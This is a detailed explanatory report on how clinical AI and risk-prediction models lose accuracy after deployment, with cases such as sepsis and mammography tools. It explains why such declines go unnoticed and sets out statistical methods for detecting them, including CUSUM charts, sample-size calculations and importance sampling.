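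The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that calibration and the algorithm's overall ability to rank patients did not markedly decline. Sensitivity can still drop substantially in this situation, because if most scores decrease a little, patients stay in much the same order but more of them fall below a fixed threshold of 10%.

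The University of Michigan hospital's AI committee switched off the Epic sepsis alert in April 2020 because it was producing spurious alerts, according to Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee. Before the pandemic, fever was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis. Covid-19 also causes fever, so the same temperature became weaker evidence of a bacterial infection. This was a change in P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the model's inputs, although the mix of patients had also changed.

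Their letter does not give the number of alerts or the model's accuracy before and after. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a wider study of the same model, which found that alerts rose significantly across four health systems even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. The Pennsylvania study is stronger evidence of declining performance because it compared the predictions with actual deaths.

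### Changes in the hospital's other systems

A model can also get worse when patients and diseases stay the same but the hospital records them differently. This can happen when the hospital switches laboratory suppliers or adopts a more sensitive test. For example, newer tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, detect amounts that older tests missed. A model that treats any detectable troponin as a warning sign may overestimate risk once the laboratory adopts the newer test.

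When hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the definitions of some diagnoses changed, so a model built on the old codes could become inaccurate. Even a routine update to the electronic record can change what a field means. Coding accuracy at UW Health fell after a change to a note template, which shows that such changes can also affect tools that write text.

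Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance*, cite a widely used intensive care dataset in which the AUROC of models that predicted deaths dropped suddenly when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. The timing does not prove that the new system caused the drop, but a gradual change in patients would be unlikely to produce such a sudden one.

The performance of an imaging tool depends on the scanner and its software. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a study by de Vries and colleagues of an AI system for breast cancer screening. A software update to the mammography machines subtly altered the images, and the recall rate, meaning the share of women called back for more tests, tripled even though the AI model had not changed. The study was retrospective, so these were recalls the AI would have recommended. A screening service that acted on them would have had much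 more work and worried many healthy women. Rotalinti and colleagues say the remedy is to set a new AI threshold for the updated software.

GE HealthCare's *I reviewed 160 healthcare AI papers* attributes what seems to be the same rise in recalls to an update of the AI software. The regulator's expert group cites the study directly and explains the mechanism, so its account is more likely to be right. The cause matters because a hospital that checks performance only when the AI vendor announces an update will miss a change made by the company that supplies the X-ray machines.

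Two other mammography studies suggest that this was not an isolated case. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial algorithm on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three kinds of machine and found that its performance differed considerably between them. The sample included only 130 cancers, so the results for each machine rest on few cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on a Google system that researchers first tested on 115,973 mammograms from past patients at five NHS screening services. When they ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the data had shifted enough that they had to recalibrate the threshold.

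In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the UK's Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to take extra care after any change to the AI model, the scanner or the image-processing software. A department can follow this advice only if the people who maintain the scanners know which AI tools depend on each one.

### Updates by the vendor

Vendors' updates often improve a model's average performance, but the same update can make the model worse for some patients. The clearest evidence comes from Norway's breast screening programme. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares an older and a newer version of Transpara, a commercial mammography tool, on the same 117,709 examinations from 2009 to 2018. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to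 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer.

The newer version was better overall. Its AUROC for cancers that radiologists had found at screening was 0.976, up from 0.949. It gave the top score to 689 of those 737 cancers, compared with 642 for the older version. The share of all examinations given the top score rose only slightly, from 10.1% to 10.7%.

The newer version raised 58 cancers to the top score and moved 11 down from it, for a net gain of 47. There was no net gain among interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening round has missed them. Of 200 such cancers, 23 moved up to the top score and 24 moved down from it. Both radiologists had originally read 20 of those 24 as normal. A second opinion from software could help most in such cases, but a hospital that looked only at the improved AUROC would not see that their scores had fallen.

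The study is a limited guide to what an update does in practice. Radiologists read the original mammograms without either version, so nobody knows how they would have responded to the different scores. All the images also came from one model of X-ray machine.

There is much less evidence for lung nodules, small spots on the lung that are occasionally cancer. GE HealthCare mentions a nodule detection tool whose software versions disagreed substantially, but gives no numbers. *Comparison of AI software tools for automated detection, quantification and categorization* found that two nodule tools put 38% of participants in a lung screening trial into different risk categories. Disagreement on that scale would matter to patients because the category helps determine how soon they have another scan. But the study compared different tools, not versions of the same tool, so the 38% does not measure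 the effect of an update.

Retraining a model on data from recent patients can also make it less accurate for rare diseases or small groups of patients that the new data barely include. Guan and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, the usual term in machine learning. A check of average performance may not reveal the problem, because these patients have little effect on the average.

Changes in performance are even harder to measure in language models. Guan and colleagues cite a study that gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and found that it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that was probably chance rather than a change in the model, because language models can give different answers to the same question within minutes. KFF Health News reported that a team at Mass General Brigham had this problem with a tool for finding research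 on DNA variants. To separate the effect of an update from this background variation, a hospital has to ask each question several times both before and after the update.

### How often models get worse

Some models stay accurate for years. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examined six models, one each for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a heart and diabetes centre. The researchers trained the models on older records and tested them on later ones, up to 2021. The full dataset covered about 370,000 cases. None of the models had a significant change in AUROC from year to year, and their alerts did not surge during the pandemic, which had led Michigan to switch off its sepsis alert.

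Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but the researchers calculated that this did not affect the models' usefulness for decisions. The result warrants some caution because the models ran on stored records, not in daily care, and some of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a health software company. Sepsis also occurred in only about 2% of cases, so a small decline in the sepsis models could have gone undetected.

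The studies that Guan and colleagues review had mixed results. Seven models of acute kidney injury ranked patients about as well after nine years as at the start, but their predicted risks became less accurate. Four models that predicted deaths in hospital, tested on 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland, remained effective for more than a year and then gradually declined. Five models for heart surgery in the UK showed strong evidence of decline between 2012 and 2019.

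Differences in inputs may help explain why some models stay accurate for longer than others. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* describes a lung cancer model that uses only information available at diagnosis. When tested on later patients, it had an AUROC of 0.840 and remained well calibrated without adjustment. The Pennsylvania algorithm relied on how often patients had been tested in the previous six months, which depends on how the health service is running as well as how ill the patients are. Models with inputs like this would plausibly drift more, but two examples can't establish that.

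Whether a model appears stable also depends on the measure. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* studied models that predicted deaths after surgery at one hospital. In the first wave of the pandemic, the AUROC of some models hardly changed, but the trade-off between sensitivity and positive predictive value got much worse. Only about 1% of patients died, and with an outcome that rare, a model can rank patients well and still produce mostly false alarms. Several of the reassuring studies rely mainly on AUROC, so they may overstate how stable the models would have seemed to the staff using them.

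A small decline can also matter a great deal if the model is widely used. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a national algorithm to identify veterans at high risk of hospitalization or death. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* compared its performance between 2016 and 2018 with that early in the pandemic, to separate slow changes in care from a sudden shock. Ravi Parikh told HMP Global Learning Network that positive predictive value fell by 4% over five years, which meant about 18,000 additional false positives by 2021. Among high-risk veterans receiving palliative care, the false positive rate rose from 61% to 69%. These errors did not necessarily harm patients, because palliative care can help people who are not close to death, but they made the algorithm less useful for deciding who should get that care first.

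Nobody has measured well how often drift does harm. Each of the studies above followed one model or a handful, usually because the researchers already had the data or because something had gone wrong. Journals may be more likely to publish a dramatic failure than a report of years without problems, which vendors have good reason to publicise. Parikh told KFF Health News that many institutions do not routinely monitor their tools, so some declines will have gone unrecorded.

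A reliable estimate would require a representative sample of installed models, several years of trustworthy labels, and an agreed definition of harm. Without such an estimate, a hospital has no sound basis for assuming a fixed yearly rate of decline in its budget. It has fairly good reason to expect a risk model's calibration to shift within a few years, and weaker reason to expect the model's ranking of patients to get worse.

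## Why a decline goes unnoticed

A hospital can expect drift and still miss it. To see that a model has become worse, someone has to compare its predictions with what happened to the patients. That information is often late or incomplete, and the model's own alerts can distort it. In many hospitals, it is also unclear who is responsible for checking.

### Late and missing labels

Dolin, Li and colleagues treat the shortage of labels as a central obstacle to monitoring. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), a position paper from Arizona State University, they write that labels are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

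How soon a hospital can check a prediction depends on the outcome being predicted. A radiologist can often confirm a suspected brain haemorrhage the same day. The University of Pennsylvania's algorithm predicts death within 180 days, so nobody can fully check a prediction until about six months later. If a hospital reviews such a model's predictions in quarterly batches and a fault begins on 1 April, it won't have complete outcomes for the April-to-June batch until the end of December, nine months after the fault began.

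Some labels never arrive. Doctors order tests when they suspect something, so a patient the model flags is likely to get a test that also provides a label, while an unflagged patient may not.

In the hypothetical hospital described earlier, the sepsis model flags 800 of 1,000 cases. If its sensitivity dropped from 80% to 60% and its specificity stayed the same, staff would get 2,500 alerts a year instead of 2,700, or about one fewer every two days. The share of correct alerts would fall from 30% to 24%, but the hospital would know this only if it recorded whether each alert was correct. The 200 additional missed cases would be among 17,500 patients without an alert. If auditors read 500 of those patients' records at random, they would find about 11 missed cases on average, compared with six before the decline. A difference that small between two audits could easily be due to chance.

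Hospitals do find some of the cases a model misses. Patients with untreated sepsis usually get sicker until a doctor makes the diagnosis, and hospitals record deaths whether or not a model predicted them. Missed cases are hardest to find when the disease develops slowly, because the patient may be diagnosed years later at another hospital.

### When successful treatment looks like a false alarm

Many models exist to prevent the events they predict. If an alert leads to treatment and the treatment works, the event doesn't happen, and the alert looks like a false alarm in the record.

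Suppose the hospital in this example also has a model that predicts emergency transfers to intensive care, with the same accuracy as the sepsis model. If no one responded to the alerts, 1,000 of the 20,000 patients would be transferred. The table shows how the model would appear to perform if treatment prevented some of the transfers it correctly predicted.

| | None prevented | A quarter prevented | Half prevented |
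|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and transferred | 800 | 600 | 400 |
| Flagged, not transferred | 1,900 | 2,100 | 2,300 |
| Not flagged, but transferred | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Not flagged, not transferred | 17,100 | 17,100 | 17,100 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 75% | 67% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 30% | 22% | 15% |

The model gives every patient the same score in all three columns. But when treatment prevents half of the predicted transfers, the 400 patients who benefited count as false alarms, and the apparent positive predictive value halves.

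In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) tested how large this distortion could be. Using the data behind a published model, they simulated additional treatment for the patients the model flagged. The AUROC appeared lower as staff treated those patients more often and as the treatment worked better, although the model's real ability to predict had not changed. In further simulations where alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and positive predictive value by about 65%.

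Ansari and colleagues warn that a hospital could respond by updating or abandoning a model that works. Managers who know about this effect could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real decline as a sign of success. The total number of transfers can help them tell the difference. In the table it falls from 1,000 to 600, which suggests that treatment is helping, but it could also fall because that year's patients were less ill.

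The share of unflagged patients who stay well avoids the distortion, provided the model influences care only through its alerts. It is 98.8% in all three columns. But it changes little when the model's performance really declines. If sensitivity fell to 60%, the share would still be 97.7%.

### Retraining on altered records

The usual fix for a model that seems to have drifted is to retrain it on recent patients. But when the model has helped prevent a patient's deterioration, that patient's record pairs test results that signalled danger with a good outcome. *Predicting acute kidney injury at hospital re-entry* (2018) gives the example of a doctor who recognises that a patient is at high risk and prevents the injury by giving extra fluids. A model trained on that record learns to associate a dangerous history with a good outcome. According to the paper, neither internal nor external validation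 can detect this bias.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the damage this could do, using records of 130,000 critical care admissions from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The final version of the paper appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023.

In one experiment, researchers divided the Boston records into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict deaths. To simulate its use in the next period, they changed the outcome from death to survival for some of the patients it had correctly flagged. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process, each time setting the threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

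Even a small benefit to patients made the retrained model much less accurate. When treatment saved 5% of correctly flagged patients, specificity after one retraining was 27%, compared with 44% when it saved nobody. The model would therefore have wrongly flagged 73 of every 100 survivors, up from 56. The AUROC was 0.74 instead of 0.82. In the published study, models lost between 9% and 39% of their specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). These losses are relative, so the difference between 44% and 27% is a 39% loss.

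Successful treatment may not explain all of this. The simulation also assumed that staff neglected 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly judged to be at low risk, and that these patients died. Deaths among patients who looked well would also make a retrained model less accurate. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 60% when treatment saved nobody, 48% when it saved 5% of correctly flagged patients and 41% when it saved half of them. Saving ten times as many patients lowered specificity by only 7 more percentage points, which would make sense if neglect caused much of the initial drop.

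A model can also damage the data for other models. When the team simulated using two models together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, because acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition and made the other prediction out of date. Few hospitals run only one tool, and Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals using AI in 2025 reported an average of about nine uses, though some were administrative.

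The team tried to correct for this by telling the model which patients staff had treated because of a prediction, or by leaving those patients out. Neither method fully restored the lost specificity, and both require a hospital to record which predictions staff acted on. Akhil Vaid, who led the study, urged health systems to start keeping such records promptly (Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*). The experiments show how large the problem could become under the team's assumptions, but nobody has measured it this way in a working hospital.

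### What an average can hide

A hospital with good labels can still miss a decline if it tracks the wrong metric. Vaid's team simulated a hospital that used a model to prevent kidney injury and later trained a second model to predict deaths. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 were linked to a kidney injury, so preventing injuries also changed who died. When half of the first model's correct alerts prevented an injury, the second model's AUROC was 0.83 instead of 0.86, a difference few hospitals would worry about. But its specificity was 54% instead of 63%, and it overestimated patients' risks.

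Averages can also hide a failure in one group of patients. Suppose 100 of the assumed hospital's 1,000 sepsis cases occur in patients on dialysis, and the model's sensitivity for them drops from 80% to 50%. Its overall sensitivity falls only from 80% to 77%. A quarterly check would include about 250 sepsis cases, too few to easily distinguish a three-point drop from chance. The check would need to report sensitivity for dialysis patients separately, but with only 25 cases a quarter, that figure would be very imprecise.

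Bedside staff have the same difficulty. A clinical informaticist (a specialist in hospital data systems) interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) described how it could happen. One nurse might notice a tool failing for a middle-aged Muslim woman, and another might see a similar case months later. Each would think it was a one-off unless someone connected the two.

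### A job that nobody owns

Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 people who work on AI in healthcare, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Ten were clinical informaticists, five were legal or ethics experts, three were computer scientists and three were clinicians. The researchers found them through personal contacts, academic websites and referrals from other interviewees. Two researchers then coded the transcripts for common themes.

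Nearly everyone knew that models could decline or be biased, but the researchers found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining AI, even at large academic hospitals. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier nobody had been monitoring anything, so the hospital began by checking once a year. A computer scientist had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results unnoticed for six months, until a researcher said the data made no sense.

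When asked who should do the monitoring, interviewees often named someone else. A computer scientist who develops models did not think it was a machine learning researcher's job, but doubted that hospital IT teams could take it on because old software already overwhelmed them. Another interviewee said that IT departments were "too busy keeping the lights on". Hospitals may also lose the people they train for the work. One informaticist said the team could afford to hire only junior engineers, who left for better-paid jobs once they were good at it.

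Owens and colleagues call this a responsibility vacuum and offer two explanations. The first is competition. An informaticist said that people know about the problems but add, "I don't want to be left behind." The second is that hospitals benefit from not knowing, because they are not always liable for harms they didn't know about. The interviews support the first explanation more directly, and the paper bases the second mainly on sociological research about ignorance in institutions.

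The sample is small, and all the interviewees do some academic research, so they may be more critical of current practice than most hospital staff. Some hospitals, such as Duke and UW Health, also do better.

### What hospitals say they check

National surveys seem to show much more monitoring than the interviews do. Healthcare Dive reported that in 2023, 61% of US hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own health system's data, and 44% had tested them for bias. The figures come from a *Health Affairs* study of 2,425 hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota, where its lead author works. For 2024, a federal report put these shares at 82% and 74%, and found that 79% had evaluated or monitored models after installation.

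The apparent jump between the two years is mostly a difference in counting. The federal report, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), separates hospitals that checked any of their models from those that checked most or all:

| Type of check | Any models, 2023 | Any models, 2024 | Most or all, 2023 | Most or all, 2024 |
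|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| After installation | Not asked | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

The *Health Affairs* figures are almost identical to the 2023 figures for hospitals that checked most or all of their models, so they probably count only those hospitals. Two of the study's researchers used this stricter standard in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). On a like-for-like comparison, the share of hospitals checking any models hardly changed, while the share checking most or all of them rose by 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias. Some of that rise could reflect a change in which hospitals responded, since the response rate fell from 58% to 51%, although the researchers weighted the results to adjust for this.

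The survey's standards are also low. It has no questions about how often hospitals check a model or what they measure, so the yearly check that the informatics officer described to Owens and colleagues would count as monitoring. Evaluations could use data from the hospital "or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes because its parent organisation had tested the model on patients elsewhere. This is one way the survey and the interviews could both be right.

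In a 2024 survey, respondents at 18% of hospitals using predictive AI did not know whether their hospital had monitored any models after installation. The survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know, probably no one is monitoring the models closely.

The survey suggests that hospitals do have people in charge of evaluating models. Three-quarters said that more than one person or group was accountable, and a quarter named four. Only 41% named IT staff. Even with several groups accountable, a hospital may have nobody with time to run the checks.

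Among hospitals using predictive AI, 38% of independent hospitals monitored most or all of their models after installation, compared with 62% of those that belonged to a larger system. This difference fits the earlier cost estimates for small hospitals.

Published figures on checking AI cover only predictive models, and the latest national ones appear to be from 2024. The 2025 survey results from Richwine and colleagues show that the share of hospitals using generative AI had more than doubled in a year, to 77%, but they don't cover evaluation. The American Hospital Association (2026) has since included questions about evaluating both predictive and generative AI in its latest survey.

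Vendors may not monitor their tools for a decline after deployment. Dolin and colleagues report that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment, a figure they take from a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI devices. The true share may be higher, because a review of what manufacturers report can miss plans that they keep private. But a hospital cannot rely on a plan it has never seen, and a vendor that has a plan may not carry it out.

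### Whether clinicians would notice

Doctors and nurses sometimes notice when a tool goes wrong, and people often argue that this makes formal monitoring less important. Interviewees in Owens and colleagues' study described clinical staff who realised that a tool was not working as intended and told its developers.

Clinicians are more likely to notice spurious alerts, like those from Michigan's sepsis model, than missing ones, because spurious alerts interrupt them. The Pennsylvania algorithm failed to send some reminders, and a doctor who doesn't get a reminder has no reason to notice that one was due.

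Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes clinicians less reliable at catching an AI tool's errors. It could also corrupt the labels used to check the tool's accuracy. If a radiologist wrongly agrees with the tool that a scan is normal, and the hospital uses the radiologist's report as the label, the tool's mistake will count as a correct answer.

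Even a clinician who questioned every output would see only a few patients and would rarely know how the model performed for the rest. A legal expert interviewed by Owens and colleagues compared relying on the physician to catch errors to telling a soccer team, "Everybody off the field except the goalie."

Clinicians who do notice a fault may not report it. The FDA's public database, MAUDE, collects reports of harm and malfunction involving medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the MAUDE reports on AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. Much of the information was missing, and the rest was often vague, inaccurate or misleading. The most significant risks, such as training data that did not represent the patients, did not appear in the reports.

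*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared by July 2023 had any reported adverse events, a lower rate than for other devices cleared by the same route. The lower rate could mean that AI devices are safer, but adverse event reports may not capture every problem. As of 2023, manufacturers had recalled 5.8% of the AI devices, so at least a few recalled devices had no reported adverse event.

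Underreporting is plausible because the harm is often indirect. If an AI tool gives a patient a low risk score and treatment starts late, the doctor may attribute the harm to the illness. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the protocol for a review of such reports, predicted before any results were available that indirect harms would be especially underreported. None of these studies counted the faults that users noticed but did not report, so they do not show what share of faults reaches a regulator.

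## Methods for detecting a decline

Hospitals need to check routinely for a decline because they can't rely on staff or adverse event reports to reveal one. The most direct method is to compare the model's predictions with labels. Where labels come late or cost too much, a hospital can instead track the model's inputs and outputs, which is much cheaper, but a change in either doesn't prove that the predictions have become less accurate.

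### Control charts

Every model makes mistakes, and their number varies by chance. A sepsis model with 80% sensitivity that is applied to 20 cases a week will miss four in an average week, but about once every three months it will miss seven or more. A hospital that investigated every bad week would waste a lot of time.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends control charts, a tool from manufacturing that hospitals already use for other quality checks. A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that mark its normal range. When a value crosses a limit, staff look for a cause.

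The simplest charts evaluate each result separately, which works well for sudden, large failures. But if sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, the model would miss six of 20 cases in an average week instead of four, a difference that is hard to tell from chance. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence across cases. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, CUSUM detects small, gradual changes better than methods that compare one block of time with another.

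To set up a CUSUM, the hospital first decides how large a decline matters, here a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. Each confirmed sepsis case then changes a running sum, depending on how much likelier the result would be at 70% than at 80%:

- A missed case has a probability of 0.3 at the lower sensitivity and 0.2 at the higher one, so it adds ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41.
- A caught case has a probability of 0.7 or 0.8, so it adds ln(0.7/0.8), or about -0.13.
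- If the sum would drop below zero, it stays at zero. Otherwise a long run of good results could hide a later decline.
- An alarm sounds when the sum passes a limit that the hospital has set in advance.

Six cases might look like this:

| Case | Result | Change | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | -0.13 | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | +0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | Caught | -0.13 | 0.27 |
| 4 | Missed | +0.41 | 0.68 |
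| 5 | Missed | +0.41 | 1.08 |
| 6 | Caught | -0.13 | 0.95 |

About three caught cases cancel one miss. At 80% sensitivity the model catches four cases for every miss, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At 70% it catches only 2.3, and the sum rises by about 0.28 for every ten cases.

The limit determines how often the hospital gets a false alarm and how long it takes to detect a real decline. The table gives approximate averages for both, assuming a hospital with 1,000 sepsis cases a year.

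| Limit | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting a fall to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 840 cases, or 10 months | 80 cases, or 4 weeks |
| 4 | 2,500 cases, or 2.5 years | 115 cases, or 6 weeks |
| 5 | 7,000 cases, or 7 years | 150 cases, or 8 weeks |

Raising the limit from 3 to 5 makes false alarms about one-eighth as frequent but less than doubles the delay in detecting a decline. A hospital running one model might accept a false alarm every ten months. With 50 models, it would get more than one a week and would probably choose a higher limit.

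Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, tested CUSUM on a public collection of mammograms from Emory. They looked for an abrupt change of 1.5 standard deviations in the model's test negativity rate, which usually means the share of examinations called negative. The chart detected the change within five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. At about 40 examinations a day, they expected almost no false alarms over 60 days.

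Detection took only five days partly because the change was large. If a model called 80% of 40 daily examinations negative, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so the change to be detected would be nine or ten points. Every examination also counts towards the share called negative, whereas only cancers count towards sensitivity. In the Norwegian screening data described earlier, fewer than 1% of examinations involved a cancer. At 40 examinations a day, that is roughly one cancer every three days, so collecting 80 cases would take about eight months.

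Some measures, such as the AUROC, do not suit a case-by-case chart because they need a batch of patients. The hospital has to calculate them for each batch and plot the results. A fall in any accuracy measure also does not show whether the patients or the disease has changed. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest separate charts for a model's inputs and for the relation between inputs and outcomes. In their simulation of a model that predicts low blood pressure, both the inputs and the relation changed at the 30th patient, and the alarm came five patients later.

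### How many labels a check needs

Some hospitals will prefer an occasional audit to a continuous chart. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 70%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real fall. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The number of confirmed sepsis cases it needs is:

**n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 109**

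The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

A hospital with 1,000 sepsis cases a year would have 109 cases in just under six weeks. One with 100 cases a year would need 13 months. The larger hospital would also need 13 months to check sensitivity in dialysis patients alone if they accounted for 100 of its sepsis cases a year. Detecting a fall to 75% instead of 70% would require about 420 cases, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

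These figures assume the hospital already knows who had sepsis. If clinicians have to find the cases by reading randomly chosen charts, and 5% of patients have sepsis, they will need to read about 2,200 charts to find 109 cases. At an assumed ten minutes a chart, that is about 360 hours, nearly five times what Stanford estimated for repeating its whole audit in one clinical setting. Reading only the charts of flagged patients would be much quicker, since 30% of them have sepsis, but it would not find any cases that were never flagged.

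### Reading fewer charts

A hospital can reduce the work by choosing charts more carefully, for example through stratified importance sampling. An analyst first divides the patients into groups, called strata, such as wards or age bands, and samples from each in proportion to its size. Within each group, the analyst picks patients more often if their scores suggest that the model may be wrong about them. These patients are overrepresented in the sample, so each counts for less in the final estimate.

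The hypothetical hospital can estimate how many sepsis cases its model misses by reading a larger share of charts from patients who scored just below the alert threshold. Suppose the model misses 200 cases among the 17,300 patients without an alert, and 160 of those cases are among the 2,000 patients just below the threshold. If clinicians read 400 of those 2,000 patients' charts and 600 of the rest, they would find about 32 missed cases in the first group and one or two in the second. Each case found represents five missed cases in the first group and about 25 in the second, which gives an estimate close to 200. With randomly chosen charts, clinicians would have to read about 1,900 instead of 1,000 to get an equally precise estimate.

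Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested the method on six datasets. They compared its mean squared error, a measure of how far estimates fall from the truth, with that of random sampling:

| Dataset | Labels used | Gain over random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 50 | 1.65 times |
| Credit card default | 500 | 1.42 times |
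| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.97 times |

A gain of 1.65 means that a hospital could get the same precision with about 40% fewer labels. If the search for sepsis cases benefited as much, the hospital would need about 1,300 charts instead of 2,200. This is only a rough guide, because the study estimated overall error rates, not sensitivity. The breast cancer test set also had only 285 cases, and the model got about seven of them wrong.

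The method depends on the scores being a reasonable guide to where the errors are. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling without the strata did slightly worse than random sampling, at 0.92. On a second set of handwritten digits, adding the strata reduced the gain from 3.44 to 2.20. Drift could cause a more serious problem in a hospital, because a model that has worsened may be confidently wrong about patients who used to be easy. The sample would include few of those patients, and each one found would have a large effect on the estimate.

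Language models could also save work by reading the charts. *Who labels best*, which compares ways to label CT reports for blood clots in the lungs, says that language models can handle varied wording, uncertainty and negation, which are difficult for hand-written rules. *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports using GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B* found it feasible to extract data from radiologists' reports with these models. To protect patients' privacy, a hospital would need a secure cloud service or its own hardware.

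Even a fairly accurate language model would be a poor substitute for clinicians in this task. If it correctly labelled 95% of patients with sepsis and 95% of those without, then among 20,000 patients it might correctly identify 950 sepsis cases and wrongly label another 950 patients as having sepsis. If the hospital counted all 1,900 as sepsis cases, and the language model's errors were unrelated to the sepsis model's, the sepsis model's sensitivity would appear to be 45% when it was really 80%.

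The language model would be far more useful as a filter. If clinicians read only the charts that it labelled as sepsis, they would need to read about 220 charts, a tenth of the original number, to confirm 109 cases. They should still read a sample of the other charts, because the language model may miss the same unusual cases as the sepsis model. Labels taken from clinicians' reports also contain the clinicians' mistakes, including any that the tool led them to make.

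None of these methods helps until the outcome has happened. Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring an earlier outcome as a stand-in. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, a hospital could check how well it predicts five-day survival. This might raise some false alarms, but it would shorten the wait by 25 days.

When treatment has prevented the predicted event, the cleanest solution is to withhold the model's predictions for a random selection of patients and measure its accuracy on them. But if the model helps patients, some of them lose that benefit, and Feng and colleagues say that hospitals would need to examine the ethics first. Statistical adjustment avoids that problem but relies on strong assumptions that would have to hold throughout the monitoring. Feng and colleagues conclude that there is no definitive solution yet.

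### Tracking inputs and outputs

The simplest methods that don't need labels compare a model's recent inputs with those from a reference period, usually its training data. For a single measurement such as temperature, an analyst can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The analyst calculates the share of patients at or below each temperature in both periods, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. If chance would rarely produce a gap that large, the analyst concludes that the inputs have shifted.

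A scan has too many pixels to test one at a time, so software first reduces it to a shorter list of numbers. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, did this for chest X-rays at two NHS trusts and looked for images that were unlike the rest. They found a small proportion of such images, most of which had quality problems that staff could fix.

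Outputs are easier to track because there are fewer of them. A hospital can plot the average score or the share of patients flagged each week. At the University of Pennsylvania's clinics, staff could have seen the mortality algorithm flagging fewer appointments months before they knew which patients had died.

Luis and colleagues also tracked the outputs of two commercial X-ray tools. For each finding, such as a suspected nodule, they estimated how often the tool should report it given the patients' age and sex. They then used a CUSUM chart to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the tool would report the finding. They set the chart's limits by simulating 5,000 runs of a stable tool and accepting false alarms in about 5% of them. Most findings stayed stable.

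They also measured how often clinicians accepted the tools' results. Four readers at each trust reviewed 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed level at one trust and rose at the other, which could mean that readers there were becoming less critical of it. A hospital that checked only agreement might mistake such a rise for an improvement in the tool.

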